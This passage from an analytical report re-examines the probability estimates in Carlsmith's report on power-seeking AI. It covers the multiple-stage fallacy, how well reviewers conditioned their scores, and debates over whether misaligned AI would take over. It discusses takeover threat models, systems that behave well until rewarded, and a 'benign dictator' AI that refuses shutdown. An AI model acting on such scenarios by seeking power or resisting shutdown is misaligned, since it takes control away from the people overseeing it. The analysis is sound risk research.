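Only half of the eight-point gap comes from splitting a premise. One score of 95% for the last three premises became 95% × 95% × 100%, or about 90%. That change alone would have lowered the total to 73%. The rest comes from Alignment Difficulty, which is a single step in both versions. Soares gave Incentives 100%, so assuming it should not have changed his score for Alignment Difficulty, but that score fell from 95% to 90%.

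Soares chose the six numbers off the cuff, to the nearest five points. If rounding had lowered each of the four numbers below 100% by nearly 2.5 points, the unrounded total would have been about 77%, and the gap would disappear. He had also predicted the result before calculating it. The test therefore illustrates how an extra step can lower someone's total, but it is poor evidence of how much it usually does. A better test would have given some reviewers three premises and others six.

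The gap lowered Soares's total by only a tenth, which is little compared with the disagreement among the reviewers. But his scores were so high that his case may understate the effect on others. Suppose a more moderate reviewer would give the last three premises 50% as a group but scores each one at 70% when asked separately. The product of the three scores is 34%, which lowers this reviewer's total by almost a third.

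The number of steps can't directly account for the gap between Soares and Carlsmith, because Soares's total is about 17 times as high on the same three premises. He gives Alignment Difficulty 95% and the final premise 95%, while Carlsmith gives them 35% and 20%. Carlsmith attributes the gap to his putting more weight on optimistic possibilities across many questions, such as how easy alignment is and how competently people respond. Soares saw little evidence that Carlsmith had made his conditional scores extreme enough. Either explanation would produce the same moderate scores, so we can't tell from the scores alone which is right.

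### What could tie the premises together

Carlsmith's main reply is that some outcomes do require several unlikely things. His example is a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone assessing that prediction should multiply the probabilities. He argues that the skill is in choosing steps that show how many separate things an argument needs, without inventing more. He thinks an argument for AI catastrophe needs at least two, since AI has to arrive and then everyone has to die as a result, and that three is close to the minimum.

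If one fact affects several premises, Carlsmith would make that fact a premise. A forecaster could begin with the probability that Trump is a very effective campaigner, then estimate his chances both if he is and if he isn't. This approach also gives the correct total in the earlier example of three safety failures, and the forecaster doesn't need to update after every step.

Carlsmith doubts that a single fact links his premises in this way. The difficulty of alignment, the timing of advanced AI and the quality of civilization's response seem to him largely independent. His view is more convincing for some pairs than for others. The date when APS systems become possible doesn't make alignment inherently harder, but an early date leaves less time to work on it, and Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if advanced AI came after 2070.

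The later premises are more closely linked. Carlsmith partly accepted the charge on this point, telling Soares that he was thinking about revising his Disempowerment score "to reflect greater correlation" between worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where humanity loses power altogether.

Premises can also be correlated in a person's beliefs when the facts behind them are unrelated. Carlsmith's best candidate for a source of this correlation was the possibility that "Eliezer is right about stuff," meaning that Yudkowsky's overall view of AI is accurate. Each premise that came true would be evidence for that view and so raise the scores of the others. Carlsmith suggested an alternative argument in which a person estimates the chance of advanced AI by 2070 and then the chance that the pessimists at MIRI are right.

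A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a reader accepts Carlsmith's 65% for Timelines and thinks there is a 20% chance that Soares is right about what follows. If he is right, the probability of catastrophe once APS systems are possible is about 90%. If the reader puts that probability at 3% if Soares is wrong, the total is 65% × (20% × 90% + 80% × 3%), or about 13%. Most of that comes from the chance that Soares is right. A reader who scored six premises one at a time, without asking which view each one supports, could easily get a lower total.

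### Breaking survival into steps

Carlsmith's appendix also includes versions of the argument that estimate the chance of avoiding catastrophe, at about 95%. Soares thought these did nothing to answer his objection. In them, humanity is safe if any one of the premises for catastrophe fails, so moderate scores give a high chance of survival for the same reason they give a low chance of catastrophe. With six scores of 50%, the chance of survival is 63 in 64. Carlsmith replied that he had written these versions for a different purpose, to counter the feeling that it is more virtuous to be skeptical of a claim, whatever the claim is.

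Soares wanted a list of things that must all go right. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and are good at it. Someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these weren't his own numbers. He used them to show that assigning moderate probabilities to each step can make either survival or catastrophe look unlikely, depending on which one a forecaster breaks into steps.

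Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that humanity needs all three. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for instance, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If humanity were certain to survive with everything on the list, and had even a one-in-three chance otherwise, its overall chance of survival would be about 48%. Soares's list has the same weakness Yudkowsky warned about, since the steps it presents as necessary may only be helpful.

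Lifland also objects to the framing. He compares the problem to a strategy board game, where good players look for positions from which they are likely to win. For AI, such a position would be one in which nobody will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. Carlsmith's premises describe how a catastrophe would happen, and Lifland thinks this leads readers to picture one dangerous system, or one group of them, and to forget how many developers have to avoid deploying one.

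If 20 developers each had a 95% chance of never deploying such a system, and their chances were independent, there would be only a 36% chance that none of them deployed one. But developers share methods and face some of the same rules, so this calculation could exaggerate the danger. Lifland mainly objects to what reviewers imagine when they score a premise. The High-Impact Failures premise already covers every developer, because it is about whether "some" deployed systems seek power in damaging ways, but a reviewer who pictures one careful company will score it too low.

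Carlsmith thought that estimating the chance of a nearly ideal future would bring in too many other issues, including AI misuse and risks unrelated to AI. He accepted that the report could say more about the need to reach a state where nobody deploys such systems. Lifland answered that even someone studying only obvious catastrophes has to work out which states would be stable enough to prevent them.

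### Routes that the premises leave out

Soares and Carlsmith both think that a power-seeking catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, but they disagree about how much probability this adds. Carlsmith argues that almost any such catastrophe would involve capable systems, enormous damage and the loss of human control, so the only premises likely to be false are Incentives and Alignment Difficulty. For example, researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, or people might make a fatal mistake even though alignment is easy. Soares's extra probability comes mostly from accidental deployment of systems that didn't look attractive to deploy, and from a general category of surprises.

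Carlsmith doesn't believe these routes account for more than half of the total risk. If they accounted for half, his original 5% would become 10%. That is a large correction for anyone using his estimate to make decisions, but still far below Soares's 77%. The correction is also unrelated to conditioning, because a reviewer could give accurate conditional probabilities for all six premises and still miss these catastrophes.

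People arguing about the report in 2025 and 2026 often treated the two problems as one. One critic on LessWrong called 5% a "Multiple Stage Fallacy risk estimate" and complained that Carlsmith gave only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. Another participant pointed out that the Incentives step concerns strong incentives to build APS systems, which is a narrower claim, and the critic accepted the correction. But the second participant still thought the report committed the fallacy, on the grounds that AI could easily take over without such incentives, which is an objection about an omitted route.

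A third participant thought the premise was already true and offered to bet on it, suggesting that spending more than $1 billion a year should count as a strong incentive. The second participant would not put the probability above 90% or 95%, because some other kind of system might be more competitive by the time APS systems become possible. Much of this exchange was about what Carlsmith's premise meant.

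### Saying "I condition" and doing it

Others have made the same charge against pessimists. In the dialogue that opens *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a pessimist argues that perhaps two dozen things will change between the period when people can still correct AI systems and the period when they can't, so some of the fixes are bound to fail on the first real attempt. The other character asks whether this is the same fallacy applied to survival. Image generators now make pictures people enjoy, but a similar list of challenges, from drawing hands to choosing pleasing colors, could have "proved" that AI never would. That argument would have failed because the challenges weren't independent.

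A related post, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, describes how listing many routes to an outcome can make that outcome look too likely. So forecasters can't avoid bias just by replacing a list of necessary steps with a list of alternatives.

In one reply to the dialogue, a commenter jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy," the belief that the chain rule is false. The commenter thinks people focus on the name and forget the two actual mistakes, which are treating optional stages as required and failing to condition each stage on the earlier ones.

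Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, looks for both mistakes in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The reviewer, a blogger called Bentham's Bulldog, lists five things that could prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI and gives them probabilities of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%, which leaves a 2.6% chance that all five fail. The blogger denies committing the multiple-stage fallacy, writing that he is "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages."

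Harms replies that saying this isn't enough. He objects in particular to the blogger's appeal to "the outside view on each step," which means relying on general uncertainty instead of the details of the assumed world. Harms imagines someone who breaks the next century into years and decides that a 99% chance of surviving AI sounds reasonable for each. Together, those estimates imply a 63% chance that AI kills everyone, even though the person never considered what the world would be like in, say, 2093.

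Harms also lists routes that the five stages leave out, including deliberate misuse and a gradual loss of human influence. The 2.6% covers only misaligned AI, so leaving out misuse isn't an error. The blogger gives a separate estimate of about 8% for catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

A conditioning failure is more likely in the two scores of 70%. The first is the chance that current training methods, mainly reinforcement learning from human feedback, will be enough to avoid catastrophic misalignment. The second is the chance that researchers will find another solution if those methods fail. One of the blogger's reasons for the second score is that developers can direct a system's drives through reinforcement learning, but that score is conditional on this approach having failed. He also expects future AI systems to help with alignment research, which could still happen if current methods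 fail. The second score therefore has some support, but less than he suggests.

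## What the published scores show when multiplied and compared

Carlsmith's reviewers, like the blogger Harms criticized, may have tried to condition on the earlier premises without fully succeeding. Arithmetic on their published scores can show which disagreements such a failure might explain, but not what the reviewers were picturing. The calculations below are original to this report, except where a reviewer did the multiplication.

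### Products and stated totals

Nine reviewers scored all six premises. Lifland's scores, for example, multiply like this:

65% × 90% × 75% × 90% × 80% × 95% = 30%

The table gives the same product for everyone whose scores allow it, along with two partial products. One leaves out Timelines and gives the chance of catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems become possible. The other multiplies only the first three scores and gives the total a reviewer would have reached by assigning 100% to each of the last three premises.

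| Reviewer | Stated overall figure | All six scores | Without Timelines | First three scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 65% | 44% | 57% | 52% |
| Lifland | 30% | 30% | 46% | 44% |
| Levinstein | 12% | 11% | 15% | 32% |
| Nanda | 9% | 9% | 14% | 23% |
| *Carlsmith, 2021* | *5%* | *5.1%* | *7.9%* | *21%* |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 3.5% | 6.4% | 22% |
| Wallace (no Catastrophe score) | 2% | 1.7% | 17% | 2.4% |
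| Anonymous 1 | 2% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 36% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% | 0.015% |

For eight of the nine, the product matches the stated total apart from small differences that rounding could explain. Wallace's five scores multiply to 1.7%. If he calculated his 2% and rounded it to the nearest whole number, he must have treated Catastrophe as at least 88% likely, since a lower probability would have made the total round to 1%.

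Kokotajlo is the exception, with scores that multiply to 44% and a stated total of 65%. In a comment on Carlsmith's post of the reviews, he shared a chart of the forecast his six scores imply and added that his real forecast was somewhat more pessimistic, "for reasons relating to the multiple-stage fallacy" that he had given in his review. Carlsmith lists the same worry in his summary of the review, along with an "argument from minimal deference to pessimists." This argument is apparently that anyone who gives even a little weight to the most worried experts should end up with a fairly high total.

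Kokotajlo can't have thought that only his last three scores were too low. His first three multiply to 52%, so even certainty about the rest would leave him well short of 65%. If he kept his Timelines score and his last three scores, he would need to give both Incentives and Alignment Difficulty about 100%:

77% × 100% × 100% × 90% × 95% × 98% = 64.5%

He may have believed that both premises deserved much higher scores, or his 65% may include catastrophes in which one premise is false, even though the form excluded those. The gap could come from routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out, as well as from weak conditioning.

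### Why a match proves little

If someone calculates a total by multiplying their scores, it will match the product even if the scores are wrong. In the earlier example of three safety failures, a person who entered 42% each time and reported 7.4% would be consistent but wrong by a factor of four. Lifland, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel all calculated their totals this way, so the matches don't show whether their scores are accurate.

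Garfinkel's stated total matches his product, but he wrote in a comment on Carlsmith's post that he was a little surprised by how small 0.4% was and would have predicted "closer to a couple percent at the time." That is about five times his product, whereas Kokotajlo's stated total is only one and a half times the product of Kokotajlo's scores. Garfinkel was sympathetic to the idea that splitting the argument into so many steps had biased his answer downward, even if the argument does need many things to be true. Carlsmith replied that he was also sympathetic to this idea and was thinking about how to address it.

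Fairly small changes to three of Garfinkel's scores would have raised his total to 2%: Alignment Difficulty from 15% to 26%, High-Impact Failures from 50% to 85%, and Disempowerment from 30% to 51%. He told Open Philanthropy that he found the last two hard to score separately. The trillion dollars of damage that counts as a high-impact failure could come from a financial crash, a leaked virus, a political conflict or a policy that slows growth, and some of these would require much more frightening systems than others. He would rather have skipped that step and estimated permanent disempowerment directly. But his scores for the two premises combine to 15%, and a single score replacing them would have to be 74% to bring his total to 2% without other changes. That is a big jump for a reviewer who found the report reasonable but was more optimistic than Carlsmith.

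Garfinkel's surprise at the 0.4% figure doesn't show that it was wrong. He was recalling what he would have expected his scores to imply, and the marble experiment suggests that such overall guesses tend to be too high.

Two other people also found their product too low. Soares's total is listed as above 77% for that reason. A reader who commented on the reviews got about 50% but had expected something like 65–85%, despite merging the last three premises into a single score of 95%. So all four people who compared their product with their overall estimate thought the product was low. This is weak evidence of a general bias, because the reviewers' form didn't ask for the comparison and people whose total looked about right had little reason to comment. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, added a question about this comparison when it surveyed the superforecasters in 2023.

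### Dividing a gap by premise

When two totals are products, we can divide one by the other premise by premise. Kokotajlo's product is about 84 times Aschenbrenner's:

77/25 × 90/80 × 75/40 × 90/65 × 95/20 × 98/50 ≈ 84

Each fraction is Kokotajlo's score for one premise divided by Aschenbrenner's. The next table shows Kokotajlo's scores divided by those of five reviewers with low totals. A number below 1 means the other reviewer scored the premise higher than Kokotajlo did.

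| Kokotajlo's score divided by the score of: | Aschenbrenner | Garfinkel | Wallace | Anonymous 1 | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 3.1 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Incentives | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 1.9 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| High-Impact Failures | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| Disempowerment | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Catastrophe | 2.0 | 1.3 | — | 1.4 | 1.2 |
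| Whole gap | 84 | 108 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

Timelines is the first premise, so the differences in that row cannot come from reviewers failing to condition on earlier premises. Aschenbrenner's 25% may reflect his idea of an APS system as well as his view of AI progress. He told Open Philanthropy that he would give APS systems a substantially lower probability than "very powerful/human-level AI in general," because he considered long-range strategic planning much harder to achieve than, say, a human-level language model.

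Without Timelines, Kokotajlo's combined estimate is still about 27 times Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner adopted Carlsmith's scores for the three premises from Incentives to High-Impact Failures, so the ratios for those premises compare Kokotajlo with Carlsmith. The rest of the gap is in Disempowerment and Catastrophe, which are better taken together because Aschenbrenner's scores for them overlap. His scores for the pair combine to 10% and Kokotajlo's to 93%, a ratio of 9.3. That ratio could reflect a conditioning failure, a real disagreement about whether people can stop misaligned systems, or both.

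The low totals come from low scores on different questions. Garfinkel differs from Kokotajlo mostly on Alignment Difficulty, Wallace on Timelines and Anonymous 1 on High-Impact Failures. If reviewers were generally failing to condition on the earlier premises, that should lower their later scores the most, because those are the questions where they have to assume the most. But Wallace scored High-Impact Failures higher than Kokotajlo did, and Anonymous 1 gave Disempowerment 90%.

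Wallace's total is particularly misleading because it puts him among the more skeptical reviewers, even though his scores give a 17% chance of catastrophe if APS systems become possible, compared with Carlsmith's 8%. Even with a Catastrophe score of 50%, his probability under that condition would be slightly higher than Carlsmith's.

The scores also suggest that some reviewers did not make the most basic conditioning error, which is to score a premise without assuming any of the earlier ones. The High-Impact Failures premise is about deployed APS systems, so its unconditional probability can't be higher than that of Timelines. Yet Wallace gave Timelines 10% and High-Impact Failures 95%, Aschenbrenner gave them 25% and 65%, and Garfinkel gave them 30% and 50%. If their beliefs were consistent, all three must have assumed at least that APS systems exist. Anonymous 1 must have assumed even more,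 because this reviewer gave Disempowerment a higher score than the 10% for High-Impact Failures, and disempowerment can't happen without those failures. None of this shows that the reviewers updated far enough. A reviewer could assume that APS systems exist and still forget that, in the scenario being scored, safe ones are much harder to build.

Beliefs about timing can also affect the later premises. At the 2070 deadline, Kokotajlo's 77% for Timelines is only 1.2 times Carlsmith's 65%. But in the comments on Carlsmith's post, Kokotajlo gave APS systems a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and Carlsmith gave about 20%. Kokotajlo considered this a minor difference for practical decisions, but Carlsmith thought it could matter, especially to someone who believes early arrival is much more dangerous.

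Dividing each 2030 figure by the matching 2070 figure gives the probability that each person should have put on an arrival by 2030 when the form told them to assume Timelines. It is about 65% for Kokotajlo and 31% for Carlsmith. If an earlier arrival leaves people less time to prepare, Kokotajlo's scores on the later premises should be higher than Carlsmith's, even if they agree about everything else and both condition perfectly.

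### Treating the last three premises as certain

Reviewers are most likely to have failed to condition on earlier premises when scoring High-Impact Failures, Disempowerment and Catastrophe, because these have the most earlier premises to assume. Setting all three to 100% for every reviewer shows the largest effect that low scores on them could have. The results still range from 0.015% for Thorstad to 52% for Kokotajlo. Thorstad is far below the rest because he gave Alignment Difficulty 0.1%, and the next lowest result is Wallace's 2.4%. Soares is excluded because he scored the three-premise version, where the same change would give him 81%.

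If we leave out Thorstad, the highest product was 108 times the lowest before the change and 22 times the lowest after it. If we correct only the low scorers' figures and leave Kokotajlo's at 44%, his is still 18 times Wallace's.

This test strongly favors the idea that conditioning explains the spread, because it also removes every real disagreement about the last three premises. Kokotajlo, one of the most pessimistic reviewers, gave those premises a combined 84%, and Carlsmith gave them 25%. Correctly conditioned scores would presumably be well below 100% for most reviewers, so conditioning failures on these premises probably explain much less of the spread than the test allows.

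The test changes some reviewers' totals far more than others. Anonymous 1's total rises from 2.3% to 36%, almost entirely because of the 10% for High-Impact Failures. Aschenbrenner's rises from 0.5% to 8%. Wallace's barely changes, so the way he approached the last three premises can't be the main reason it is low.

The same error could affect the scores for Incentives and Alignment Difficulty, because they are also conditional. To score Incentives, a reviewer has to imagine that APS systems are affordable and ask who would want them. A reviewer who thinks mainly about today's more limited products might underestimate the demand. Alignment Difficulty assumes that APS systems are possible and that people have strong reasons to build them, which probably means more developers and more pressure to hurry.

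Aschenbrenner's answers to Open Philanthropy show how easily a belief about timing can enter a conditional score. He expected dangerous APS systems to come "quite a bit later" than other very capable AI, which would give researchers more experience and better tools for making them safe. He called his longer timelines an important part of his optimism. But the question assumes that APS systems arrive by 2070, which he thought only 25% likely. In that world, progress has probably been faster than he expected, and the interval he was counting on may be shorter. Since he then accepted Carlsmith's 40%, it is impossible to tell whether his belief about timing affected his score.

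The issue matters more for Garfinkel, who called Alignment Difficulty the most important point on which he and Carlsmith disagreed. He described to Open Philanthropy an imaginary toy car that can turn its engine on or leave it off. Turning the engine on gives the car far more options, so it resembles a grab for power, but people could easily train the car to leave it off by giving negative feedback whenever it turned the engine on. He then asked what would make the problem harder in more realistic cases. He doubted that complexity or mistaken feedback would be enough to produce a system that tries to conquer the world, but had "some sympathy" for the idea that planning would add a lot of risk.

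Unlike the toy car, every APS system plans by definition. Carlsmith replied that a system could learn to plan and then behave well as long as that served its aims, so people would keep rewarding it without seeing the problem. Garfinkel discussed planning at length and admitted that he was fairly confused about how much it mattered. His 15% may accurately reflect his view of planning systems, or it may be too low because the simpler case was easier to picture.

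Full conditioning can also lower a score. Wallace suspected that understanding an AI system's goals is closely connected with knowing how to build an APS system at all. If he is right, people who can build one are more likely to know how to align it, so assuming Timelines should lower his score for Alignment Difficulty.

If we give every premise after Timelines 100%, each reviewer's total is just the Timelines score. Wallace would get 10%, Aschenbrenner 25% and Garfinkel 30%, all below Kokotajlo's product of 44%. So correcting even the worst possible conditioning mistakes would not bring any of the three up to 44% unless they also raised their Timelines scores.

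### Five more years of evidence on Timelines

Carlsmith and Kokotajlo argued about Timelines in December 2021. Both expected language models to keep improving for some time as developers used more computing power, but they disagreed about whether better test scores would lead to APS systems. Carlsmith quoted a new paper on Gopher, a large language model, in which the researchers found that size helped less with mathematics and logical reasoning and doubted that scale alone would bring breakthroughs in some kinds of reasoning. Models have since become very good at mathematics, although their developers changed the training methods as well as the scale.

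In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the presenter reviews seven major pieces of evidence from that year and finds them less decisive than they first look. Models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and researchers have tried to measure this by, for example, letting AI managers run a real café and shop, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The presenter considers the gap between models' performance on clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

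Other forecasts have moved earlier. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. Their milestone is the point where a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Both men had given high Timelines scores in their reviews, so their revised forecasts are a better guide to the direction of the evidence than to whether skeptics have changed their minds.

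The remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether very capable AI is a few years or a few decades away, and the Timelines premise allows until 2070. An APS system, as Carlsmith defines it, also doesn't have to handle every kind of messy work. By late 2026, Wallace's 10% is very hard to defend, and 25% or 30% also looks too low.

At least one of the three has publicly changed his outlook. In a widely read 2024 essay series, Aschenbrenner argued that AI systems could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027, which is hard to reconcile with his 25% for APS systems by 2070. It isn't clear whether Garfinkel or Wallace would give the same number today. Garfinkel is now executive director of GovAI, a research organization that aims to help decision-makers prepare for advanced AI. He writes in its annual report for 2025 that its work "has never been more important," but someone could believe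 that with almost any Timelines score.

Raising only the Timelines scores of Wallace, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel to 90% would increase Wallace's total to about 15%, three times Carlsmith's original estimate. Aschenbrenner's total would rise only to 1.9% and Garfinkel's to 1.2%. Kokotajlo, whose Timelines score is also 90%, has a total of 51%, which is still 27 times Aschenbrenner's adjusted total and 42 times Garfinkel's.

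## Why reviewers who condition still disagree about later premises

Aschenbrenner's total stays low even with a higher Timelines score, largely because he gave Disempowerment 20% and Catastrophe 50%, compared with Carlsmith's 40% and 95%. Low scores this late in the list could mean that a reviewer failed to condition on the earlier premises, but Aschenbrenner defended his Catastrophe score by reasoning from them.

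### Which systems could take over

Aschenbrenner told Open Philanthropy that he was making a "conditional probability point." The Catastrophe question assumes that AI systems have permanently taken power from nearly everyone, so he considered which systems could have done so. He argued that people would fight a system with terrible aims and probably win, but would worry much less about one whose aims were only slightly wrong. He concluded that most successful takeovers would involve subtly misaligned systems, and that many of those takeovers wouldn't be catastrophes.

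Aschenbrenner's example is an AI that maximizes GDP. It understands what GDP is, so it doesn't falsify the statistics, but it might neglect things that GDP measures badly, such as opera. He thought present-day society already does something similar and that the AI might do better. He compared the kind of takeover he thought most likely to a party you dislike winning an election.

An example with made-up numbers shows how the inference works. Suppose misalignment is equally likely to be gross or subtle. Grossly misaligned systems take over in only 10% of cases because people resist them, while subtly misaligned systems take over in 40%. Catastrophe follows 95% of takeovers by grossly misaligned systems and 30% of takeovers by subtly misaligned ones.

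| Out of 100 cases | Gross misalignment | Subtle misalignment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Takeovers | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Catastrophes | 4.75 | 6 | 10.75 |

A reviewer who ignored the assumption of a takeover would score Catastrophe at the average of 95% and 30%, or about 63%. But only 5 of the 25 takeovers involve gross misalignment, so the correct score is 10.75/25, or 43%. In this case, failing to condition raises the estimated probability of a takeover that ends in catastrophe from about 11% to about 16%.

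Carlsmith disagreed about which systems would succeed. In most futures where the first five premises are true, he expects that people wanted to stop the takeover and couldn't. We can represent a view like his by swapping the two success rates, so that grossly misaligned systems take over in 40% of cases and subtly misaligned ones in 10%. There are still 25 takeovers, but 20 of them now involve gross misalignment, and the correct score for Catastrophe is 82%. Two reviewers could therefore start with the same 63%, condition correctly, and end up almost 40 points apart.

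Even 82% is below Carlsmith's own score of 95%. He also doubts that subtle misalignment would turn out well. GDP and human welfare tend to rise together now, but he expects a powerful system could break that link by maximizing GDP. In the swapped version, his 95% would hold only if about 95% of the subtle takeovers also led to catastrophe.

The toy case leaves out the premise that AI systems have already done something like a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. That premise makes gross misalignment more likely, because an AI that merely neglects opera probably wouldn't do so much harm. If 90% of grossly misaligned systems and 30% of subtly misaligned ones cause this much damage, Aschenbrenner's success rates give a score of 58% for Catastrophe instead of 43%. He tried to explain how subtle misalignment could do damage on this scale by comparing it to climate change, which people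 tolerate, but his GDP example is hard to reconcile with the High-Impact Failures premise.

His second reason for the 50% was that evolution, though a crude process, produced humans with a sophisticated morality, so AI systems might also develop good values, perhaps better than ours. He would halve the probability of catastrophe for this reason alone. Carlsmith replied that a system trained to maximize clicks on a website wouldn't end up with anything like human morality. The two disagree about how values arise, and would still disagree even if neither had assumed a takeover.

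Aschenbrenner may also have counted his first reason twice. He had already excluded most of the subtle cases from Disempowerment, so his conditional probability point applied to few of the cases left under Catastrophe. If everything in his 20% for Disempowerment was catastrophic, his Catastrophe score should have been close to 100%, which would double his total from 0.5% to about 1%. This correction is small compared with the gap between him and Kokotajlo.

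Aschenbrenner has since become more worried about alignment itself. In his review, he expected developers to solve the basic problems because AI systems would be useless otherwise. In a later post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, he argues that training models on human ratings probably won't work for superhuman models, because people can't reliably judge what such models do. This change can affect Catastrophe even if his view of takeovers stays the same. In the toy case, raising the share of gross misalignment from 50% to 80% brings the score back up to 63%.

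Other reviewers had doubts about Catastrophe that depend less on which systems succeed. Garfinkel, who gave it 75%, told Open Philanthropy that a PS-misaligned system might act like a benign dictator, caring about welfare and inequality but refusing to let anyone shut it down. He also thought that competition might push AI systems toward the same traits whether or not people learn to align them, and that people who stayed in control might mistreat AI systems. According to Carlsmith's summary of the reviews, Tarsney, who gave Catastrophe 80%, found it plausible that humans in these scenarios should have given the systems power but didn't. Levinstein wanted more attention to the possibility that people hand over power voluntarily, which sounds close to Aschenbrenner's picture, but he gave Catastrophe 90%, which is consistent with expecting a voluntary handover to end badly.

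### How narrow is the gap between damage and takeover?

Reviewers disagree even more about Disempowerment. Aschenbrenner gave it 20%, while Kokotajlo gave it 95%, as did Soares in his six-premise test. All of them had to assume a failure that did about a trillion dollars of damage. Such a failure suggests that testing, regulation and earlier accidents weren't enough to keep dangerous systems out of use, but it might also frighten people into acting. The assumption can therefore raise or lower the score for Disempowerment, depending on which effect a reviewer thinks is stronger.

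Soares gives two reasons for pessimism in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. One is that few systems would be capable of doing a trillion dollars of damage but not of killing everyone. He thinks the usefulness of thought rises sharply once it reaches a certain quality. A million hours of work by six-year-olds might achieve nothing on a problem that fourteen-year-olds would solve in the same number of hours. If AI systems improve quickly, developers could pass through the dangerous but survivable range in a weekend.

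Carlsmith was not convinced that technology generally works this way. The first powered planes in 1903 flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time before one could cross the Atlantic. Soares's example was an AI that designs tiny machines able to kill everyone at once. He argued that getting 90% of the way to a working design wouldn't give the machines 90% of their effect, but in a later reply he granted that a system that got that far could still do many impressive things. If some of those things are harmful, the survivable range may not be so narrow.

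Carlsmith found the comparison with children's work more persuasive. He thought there might be a big gap in quality between a model and one ten times its size. He was also sympathetic to the argument about a narrow range, which led him to remark on revising his Disempowerment score to account for greater correlation.

How such a revision would affect his total is less obvious than it looks. Take 100 futures in which his first three premises are true. By his scores, 35 of them have no trillion-dollar failure, 39 have one that doesn't lead to disempowerment, and 26 end in disempowerment. Now suppose Soares is right about the narrow range and only 10 futures belong in the middle group. The other 29 have to go somewhere:

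- If they become takeovers, Disempowerment rises from 40% to 85% and Carlsmith's total rises from 5% to 11%.
- If the systems in them turn out to be too weak to do a trillion dollars of damage, High-Impact Failures falls from 65% to 36% and Disempowerment rises to 72%. The total stays at 5%.

So accepting the correlation doesn't by itself justify a higher total, because a reviewer who raises Disempowerment on these grounds may also have to lower High-Impact Failures.

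The next table divides 100 futures in the same way for the other reviewers, again assuming the first three premises are true. One row adds up to 101 because of rounding.

| Reviewer | No trillion-dollar failure | Failure without disempowerment | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares (six-premise test) | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Kokotajlo | 10 | 5 | 86 |
| Lifland | 10 | 18 | 72 |
| Wallace | 5 | 24 | 71 |
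| Nanda | 37 | 23 | 40 |
| Levinstein | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| *Carlsmith, 2021* | *35* | *39* | *26* |
| Tarsney | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Garfinkel | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Aschenbrenner | 35 | 52 | 13 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 1 | 9 |

Soares and Anonymous 1 both put very few futures in the middle column, where a large failure stops short of disempowerment. Soares puts nearly all the rest in the disempowerment column, while Anonymous 1 puts nearly all of them in the column with no large failure. Aschenbrenner puts the most futures in the middle column. He wrote that damage on the scale of climate change seemed quite plausible, but he expected people to prevent anything worse.

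### Would people heed a warning?

Soares's other reason is that he thinks people would waste the warning from a failure they survived. He calls the coronavirus pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about biological risk. He predicted that governments still wouldn't ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though its main supporters are a few academics. AI has far more powerful supporters, including businesses with huge sums at stake. He expects researchers to respond to an AI accident by saying that the system made its mistake only because it was too stupid.

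Aschenbrenner drew the opposite lesson from the same pandemic. He pointed out that regulators suspended the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over very rare side effects, and that no country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately infected volunteers, although such trials could have brought vaccines months earlier. He concluded that society is far too cautious about new technology and would take extraordinary steps to shut down AI systems that went wrong.

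Both could be right about the pandemic, because governments were quick to block products with visible risks and slow to restrict research whose risks were harder to see. The vaccine suspension is the closer comparison in one way, because High-Impact Failures assumes the systems are already in use. But a vaccine doesn't try to prevent its own withdrawal, and no government depended on that vaccine to compete with its rivals.

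Carlsmith found the example of gain-of-function research fairly compelling and raised it himself as a counterexample in his reply to Aschenbrenner. But he also told Soares that the public had reacted strongly to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which did much less damage. He then imagined a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before people regain control by turning off the entire internet and destroying many computers. He could easily imagine this leading to research bans and to countries threatening to bomb anyone who built a large enough computing cluster.

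Soares agreed that an AI killing 50 million people might be enough to change people's minds, but he didn't expect that to happen, because few systems would be capable of killing that many people but not everyone. By the end, they disagreed less about how people would respond than about how capable the first dangerous systems would be. Carlsmith made a similar point against Aschenbrenner, who had suggested that a frightening failure might lead to a moratorium. Carlsmith thought there might be only a narrow range of capabilities at which a system could scare every country into a moratorium but couldn't take over.

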